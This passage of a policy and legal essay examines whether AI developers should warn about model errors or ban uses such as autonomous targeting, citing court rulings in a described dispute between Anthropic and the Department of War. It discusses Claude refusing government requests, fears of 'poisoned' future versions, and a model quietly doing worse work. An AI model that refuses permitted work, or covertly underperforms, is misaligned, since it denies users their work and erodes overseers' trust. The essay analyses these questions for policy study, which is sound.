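The arms maker's defence depends on whether it passed the same warning on to the Army. If it did and the Army approved the munition anyway, all three of the *Boyle* conditions are probably met and the sergeant loses. If it kept the warning to itself, it loses the defence because it knew of a danger that the Army did not. The developer's warning would then be the sergeant's best evidence against the arms maker. A careful developer would also send the warning to the Army directly if it knew of the contract.

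The warning can also hurt the developer, because it proves that the developer knew about the buses and expected somebody to try the model for targeting. If the developer could have corrected the error cheaply and did not, the plaintiffs will argue that it relied on a warning instead of a safer design.

Now suppose that the terms contain only a moral prohibition, which bars customers from using the model to choose targets without a human decision because no machine should decide whom to kill. The arms maker has broken its contract, so the developer can end the licence and claim its losses. The developer can also show that targeting was never an intended use, and it would be hard to call it an accomplice. But the sergeant and the worker's family are not parties to the contract, and the clause does not reduce whatever the developer owes them.

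The prohibition also contains no information about the model's errors. An arms maker could read it and conclude that the model was excellent at recognising vehicles and that its developer had ethical objections to weapons use. If the developer knew about the model's errors with buses, it cannot easily claim that the prohibition warned anyone. It can argue that an arms maker that ignored a ban would have ignored a warning too. That is plausible, but a company that doesn't share the developer's ethics may still care a lot about error rates, because a munition that hits buses will lose it customers.

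The sergeant is probably worse off under the prohibition than under the warning. Unless its own trials revealed the problem, the arms maker knew of no hidden danger to disclose, so it meets the third *Boyle* condition. The officer who accepted the munition's residual risk did not learn about the buses either. The worker's family loses the same evidence, though *Koohi* may bar its claim anyway.

If a European army had bought the munition on the European market, the wording would matter less. The victims could sue the developer without proving that it was careless, and neither the warning nor the prohibition could limit their claim. The developer would have to argue that its model was not defective, or that the defect came from how the arms maker designed the weapon. Either text would be evidence on the second point, but the warning would be better evidence because it would show that the arms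 maker knew what its design had to guard against.

A reliability warning informs the buyer of a danger and proves that the developer knew of it, which may help or harm the developer depending on what else it did. A moral prohibition sets a limit in the contract and gives the developer remedies against a customer who crosses it. Anthropic set such a limit for the Department through its usage policy, which banned lethal autonomous warfare without mentioning errors. Amodei's public statement that frontier systems are "not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons came closer to a warning. If the Department put Claude in such a weapon, it could hardly claim that nobody had told it of a risk, but an engineer would not learn from that statement which mistakes to look for.

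## Which claim an AI developer can credibly make

A warning or a ban does little unless the people who receive it believe it. Department officials cannot open a model to see whether its maker is right, and they know that the maker has sales to protect and perhaps political opinions too. A developer's claim about autonomous targeting deserves belief to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. the developer knows the matter;
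2. other people can check the claim;
3. being wrong costs the developer something;
4. the developer acts on the claim when the facts change; and
5. someone can enforce the limit that rests on it.

The maker of the landing system does well on all five conditions when it forbids landings in fog. Its engineers know the system, and the regulator can run its own trials. Airlines buy a rival's system if the ban is needless, and the maker pays for the crashes if it lifts the ban too early. The maker drops the ban if the system performs well in fog, and until then a pilot who ignores the ban can lose a licence. A claim that fails one of the conditions may still be true, but a customer who cannot test it has less reason to rely on it.

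### Claims about reliability

Anthropic probably knows better than any customer how Claude goes wrong in general, because it trains the model and studies its failures. Judge Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026) quotes a 15 January email in which Amodei told the Department that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing the Department's operational expertise. Lin also listed the general part of Anthropic's claim as undisputed, namely that models like Claude can depart from their makers' goals and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision.

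Anthropic knows much less about targeting, which it has never tested, while the Department has the test ranges and the pictures of enemy vehicles. Such a developer can speak with authority about how its model behaves on long unsupervised tasks, but not about how often the model would mistake a bus for a troop carrier. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, told the court that the usage policy excludes "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Anthropic can vouch for "has not been developed" without any data on targets, because the phrase describes its own work. It would need such data to quantify "is not ready".

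Outsiders can check much of the reliability claim. Before the Department approves a new Claude model, the Department and the cloud providers test it on prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, so it would struggle to invent a weakness on any task they cover. Researchers at OpenAI and Google, which compete for the same contracts, backed the claim in court, though only in a personal capacity. Their opinion is better support than anything Anthropic could publish about itself, but it isn't a measurement.

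Sellers often exaggerate what their products can do and seldom understate it, so a seller who admits a weakness is usually worth taking seriously. Anthropic also stood to lose a lot. It estimated that the designation and the wider ban, if they took full effect, would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Department, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue. Amodei refused the Department's terms two days after Hegseth threatened the designation, so he knew roughly what he was risking.

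Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its "own public relations". A public refusal can attract customers and recruits, and the government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring of 2026. Lin gave these reports little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. The publicity seems unlikely to have been worth billions of dollars, but it may have offset some of the cost of refusing.

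Reliability claims also go out of date. Amodei was writing about the frontier systems of February 2026, and on 7 April Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, which it offered first for defensive cybersecurity. A customer cannot tell from the February statement whether Mythos is reliable enough to choose targets. To keep such a claim credible, a developer has to name the model, date the claim and test again with each release. If it repeats the same claim through several generations of models, customers will reasonably suspect that errors were never the real reason for the restriction.

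A developer with a moral objection may prefer to talk about errors, because a customer can't dismiss those as ideology so easily. Lin had to decide whether the Department's reasons were a similar pretext, and the signs she used would also apply to a developer. The Department gave its reasons after its decision, since Michael wrote the memorandum justifying the designation one business day after Hegseth announced it. The reasons also changed. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions. And the Department did not act as if it believed its reasons, since Michael was still trying to close a contract the day after the designation.

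Anthropic does fairly well by the same standards. Its weapons limit was in place long before the dispute over it, and Amodei gave reliability as the reason in private emails as well as in public. Its conduct is harder to interpret, because its offer of joint research fits a worry about errors, but it also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its values. A customer who hears both reasons cannot be sure that good test results would persuade the company to lift the weapons limit.

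Anthropic cannot enforce its limit on the Department's systems. But a limit based on a true claim about reliability needs less enforcement than most, because a buyer who ignores it gets an unreliable weapon, and trials may reveal this before anyone uses the weapon in war. If Horowitz is right that no weapon run by a language model would pass the Pentagon's review, the reviewers would in effect enforce Anthropic's limit for as long as the claim stayed true.

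### Claims about values

A developer needs no test data to say that machines should not choose whom to kill, and the next model will not make the claim obsolete. But the developer has no more authority on the question than any other citizen, so an official who already knows the arguments of Heyns and the Catholic theologians learns little from hearing that the developer agrees with them.

Some moral arguments have technical premises, and a developer knows more about those. Wood and Rebera argue that training cannot cover every reason for sparing an enemy, and Anthropic could say something useful about which reasons Claude notices. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance also starts from the technical point that a model can combine scattered records into a picture of a whole population. Officials have good reason to defer to him on that capability, but whether a democracy should allow its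 use is a question for everyone.

Anyone can examine a moral argument by thinking about it, but outsiders cannot see whether a company believes what it says. No trial will show a moral claim to be wrong, so the company faces no consequences for an error. If it accepts losses to keep its position, that is probably the best evidence of sincerity customers will get.

Google's weapons pledge shows that a developer's statement of values may be a poor guide to its later conduct. The pledge had no end date and no condition that would lift it. Google dropped it after less than seven years, citing global competition rather than a change of mind about the ethics of weapons. A values claim, unlike a reliability claim, is not supposed to expire, yet this one ended for reasons Google had not announced in advance. If Google had instead promised to wait for a certain error rate, outsiders could have checked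 whether that condition had been met.

Google is only one example, and it presented the pledge as its own choice, not as a rule for everyone. Companies can also bind themselves more tightly than Google did with its published principles, which its executives were free to rewrite. A developer could put a limit into a corporate charter that only shareholders can amend, or promise it in a contract with an outside body that could sue.

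Anthropic's record is mixed. In the autumn of 2025 it gave up most of its restrictions when the Department asked, and then it kept the last two at the risk of losing billions of dollars. Keeping those two is much stronger evidence of commitment than a statement of principle, but the evidence covers a few months, under one chief executive, at a company that could afford to lose the business.

Enforcement is the hardest condition for a values claim to meet. If a buyer ignores a warning about errors, the weapon may fail its trials. But a weapon built despite a moral objection may work very well, and nothing in the Department's review process would stop it. So the developer has to either detect the breach itself, which Anthropic could not do, or train the model to refuse.

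### Elected control and the supplier's veto

A developer may have no right to decide the matter even if everyone believes its claim. In his post on 27 February, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and wrote that the armed forces' future did not belong to "unelected tech executives". Blanche's version of the objection, quoted by Fox News, was that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if it is going to build them into sensitive systems.

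The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, filed the only brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer, Thayer (2026), accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot reasonably become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The institute adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical tool creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

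One can accept this argument without liking the present administration. Suppose a future supplier disapproved of one of America's allies and forbade the use of its software in that ally's defence. Many people who admire Anthropic's limits would want the government to find a way around that restriction. Voters can remove a president who uses force badly, but they have no say over who runs a software company.

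It is doubtful that a refusal amounts to a veto, because a supplier that refuses a use rules out only its own product, while a veto stops an operation whoever carries it out. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the Department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. If that was true, Anthropic could not have vetoed much, and it had offered several times to help the Department switch. The argument is stronger as a point about dependence. The Department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, so a refusal in the middle of an operation could have left officers without a tool they had planned around.

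Elected officials also have other ways to overrule a supplier. Congress could pass a law on autonomous weapons that binds both the Department and its suppliers. It has already given the President powers under the Defense Production Act, though it is uncertain whether these could be used to remove the limits from a software contract. Lawfare, a website on national security law, noted soon after the break that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act in favour of the designation. Lawfare granted that, from the government's point of view, Claude raised some worrying questions about its vendor's reliability, but found serious legal problems with what Hegseth and Trump had done.

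Several people who once exercised civilian control of the military, or served under it, took Anthropic's side. The D.C. Circuit lists briefs for the company from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, from former senior national security officials, and from former Secretary of Defense Leon Panetta, who joined with a research institute. Supporting a challenge to the designation does not commit them to Anthropic's view of weapons, but they evidently did not think that civilian control required the government to treat a supplier this way. The former officials who wrote again in October feared the effect on other defence contractors. Trade associations told Lin much the same, adding that some contracts had already ended and that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process".

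Thirty-eight employees of AI companies argued instead that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". Their argument has force even if elected officials should decide, because officials decide badly if suppliers are afraid to tell them what a tool gets wrong. The government's lawyer did little to calm that fear. When Lin asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, the lawyer would not say yes or no.

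The argument for elected control is stronger against a prohibition than against a warning. A developer that reports its model's errors gives officials information for their decision, whereas one that forbids a use has partly made the decision for them. Anthropic gave a technical reason for its prohibition, so Thayer's objection applies to the prohibition but hardly to the reason. If Anthropic had only warned the Department and left the decision to the reviewers, nobody could have accused it of seeking a veto, but it would have had no say if they ignored the warning.

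### The ruling in California

Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, Lin mainly asked whether Anthropic was the kind of danger Congress had in mind in 2010, when it wrote the law to protect military networks from attack. The Department relied entirely on a four-page memorandum by Michael. He described a "potentially manageable" negotiation that had become a threat in stages, as Anthropic insisted on its terms, asked for an approval role, argued in the press and questioned an operation. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war.

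Anthropic answered that it had no means of doing so, because it cannot access a model after delivering it. The government produced no evidence against this and instead cited the risk that a future version might be "poisoned" with hidden changes. Lin replied that the Department tests each version and decides when to install it, and that many other defence software suppliers could attempt the same thing. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

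That left distrust as the only thing that set Anthropic apart, and Lin found that it came mainly from the company's public criticism of the Department. She treated the usage policy as an open contract term, whereas Congress had written the law against covert acts. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms. She also noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos and that, according to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun to use it, both unlikely steps for officials who feared sabotage.

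This reasoning is strongest on access after deployment, where nobody disputed the facts, and less conclusive about future versions. Lin found only that the government had offered no evidence that the existing tests were inadequate, not that tests would catch every hidden change.

The government's lawyers argued that even if Anthropic had accepted the Department's terms, the company might secretly alter the model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". Lin took this as an admission that signing would not have prevented the designation. The argument also suggests, more clearly than the memorandum did, that the Department's deeper concern was the values of the people who train the model, which no contract term could change.

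### The ruling in the D.C. Circuit

The D.C. Circuit applied a statute that Congress passed eight years later and worded more broadly.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do, besides sabotage and adding malicious functions | "otherwise subvert" a system | "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
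| With what effect | to surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" its use | to surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its use |
| How the court read it | covert and hostile acts | control over the product, whatever the motive |

Anthropic argued that Congress was still thinking of hostile states and other bad actors. The majority, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the ordinary meanings of the statute's words. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, gives the definitions. To manipulate is to skilfully arrange, operate or control, and to deny is to decline to grant or allow. By those definitions, even a well-meaning company that trains a model to refuse certain requests is manipulating the product to deny a function.

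The majority then looked at what Claude had done. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Courthouse News reports that the Pentagon cited refusals of its own requests and of requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The majority also relied on the argument over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which had left the Department unsure that the model would work when needed. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

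Lin had also considered the model's refusals at the CDC. She attributed them to the use of a commercial model that was not set up for the agency's work, and noted that Anthropic had promptly helped fix the problem. Both courts described the refusals accurately, but Lin was asking whether Anthropic was hostile, and the majority whether its restrictions could interfere.

Anthropic argued that it has no back door or remote kill switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour afresh in each version. The Department could avoid new restrictions by keeping an old model, but the judges thought that it could not be expected to use AI "trapped in amber". At the oral argument in May, Katsas had already set aside the political rhetoric and the kill switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying that what remained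 was that "the model is unpredictable". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". Axios points out that other companies' models are opaque too. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, focused more on trust and warned that Anthropic might announce new red lines.

The two courts also disagreed about milder measures. Lin found no sign that the Department had considered any. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor.

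Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but they disagreed on whether the advocacy caused the designation. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Department still gave it a large contract, kept negotiating after Amodei's essay in January, and acted only when he refused the contract term (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Lin emphasised that the limits had been in place for two years without trouble, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers.

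The timing is consistent with both accounts, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the Department in the same public statement. If the refusal and the criticism had come separately, the case would be clearer both for a developer that wants a court to treat its limit as speech and for a customer that wants to treat the disagreement purely as a contract dispute.

Judge Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and did not reach the First Amendment question. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had been "honest and upfront" about its restrictions. She argued that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Department dislikes would necessarily count as manipulating its product, so Anthropic's replacement would have to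 accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. (One online summary of the D.C. Circuit case wrongly says she argued that Anthropic fell within the definition.) Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat.

The majority has a good point about "any person", since Congress had already used the narrower word "adversary" in the earlier law and chose not to repeat it. But the majority's reading of "manipulate" covers almost anything a manufacturer does. A company that fits a speed limiter to a truck has skilfully arranged the product to deny the driver a function. If that counts as manipulation, little except the Secretary's own judgment separates a supply-chain risk from an ordinary product with limits, and Henderson seems right to worry about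 the next supplier.

### Trained values as an operational risk

If Claude refuses an officer's request for a plan, the tool has not worked for the officer, but Anthropic may count the refusal as a success because it trained the model to decline. Both are right, because reliability always depends on whose task the model is meant to do.

Suppose a headquarters sends a model 1,000 requests. The model makes an honest mistake on ten of them and refuses another ten on ethical grounds, so for the headquarters it has failed 2% of the time. The mistakes are probably spread across all kinds of work, but the refusals will cluster. If all ten fall among the 40 requests that concern air strikes, the model has refused a quarter of the requests in the category where officers can least tolerate delay. A tester who reported only the 2% would leave out the refusal rate on air strikes, which matters most to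 the commander.

Such refusals would be easier to accept if the developer could list them in advance. Apart from some fixed rules, however, Anthropic trains Claude on the general principles in its constitution. The D.C. Circuit cited Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who describes a model that balances helpfulness against avoiding harm and respects privacy and political freedom. Amodei describes training that gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Because such a model weighs principles case by case, it can handle situations the rules don't cover, but nobody can list in advance everything it will refuse.

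Unpredictability can justify a reliability-based restriction, as it did in the Red Cross proposal. So a developer that trains values into a model may give its customer reason to object that the model is unreliable. This is roughly what happened in the D.C. Circuit. According to Lawfare, the government feared undisclosed guardrails that would carry out the company's private view of morality and put troops and civilians at risk. Amodei, worried about models striking when they should not, had argued that frontier models were too unreliable to choose targets. The government ended up arguing that Claude was too unpredictable to stay in its systems because it might stop when it should carry on.

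Neither worry cancels the other, but together they make the Department's original demand look strange. If Claude is too opaque to help a contractor with its paperwork, it is hardly fit to select and attack targets. The Department can reply that it wanted permission for all lawful uses, not a weapon run by Claude. That is fair, but it was still insisting on permission for a use that its own argument gave it good reason to avoid.

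Trained values can also make a model more dependable. Anthropic told the California court that it uses this training to make Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably. A model that reliably refused to strike the refugee camps and hospitals in Drinkall's simulated wars would have been better for any army that obeys the law. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to stop or ask an operator in some circumstances, but the Department objects to a private company choosing those circumstances.

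A developer can reduce the problem without giving up its values. It can make the model say when it is refusing, so that an officer can immediately turn to another tool. A model that quietly did worse work would be far more dangerous, and the Department said it feared this kind of hidden change. The developer can also test the model on the customer's typical requests before delivery, then report how often it refuses in each category and what has changed since the previous version. The Department could check these figures with the tests it already runs. They would not necessarily satisfy the D.C. Circuit majority, which thinks an open restriction can also be a supply-chain risk, but they would let the Department judge the model by measured refusal rates rather than a general suspicion.

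A developer has less difficulty if its only objection to autonomous targeting is that its model makes too many errors. It can state the limit in a contract and describe the known errors without training the model to refuse, because trials will show whether the model is fit for the job. A court might later ask why the model did not refuse, as the sergeant's lawyers would in the case of the bus. Trials don't help a developer that thinks the task is wrong for any machine. If it relies on a contract it cannot monitor, the customer can ignore the limit unnoticed. If it trains the model to refuse, an army can reasonably call the product unreliable, and the developer should say so before the army builds anything around it.
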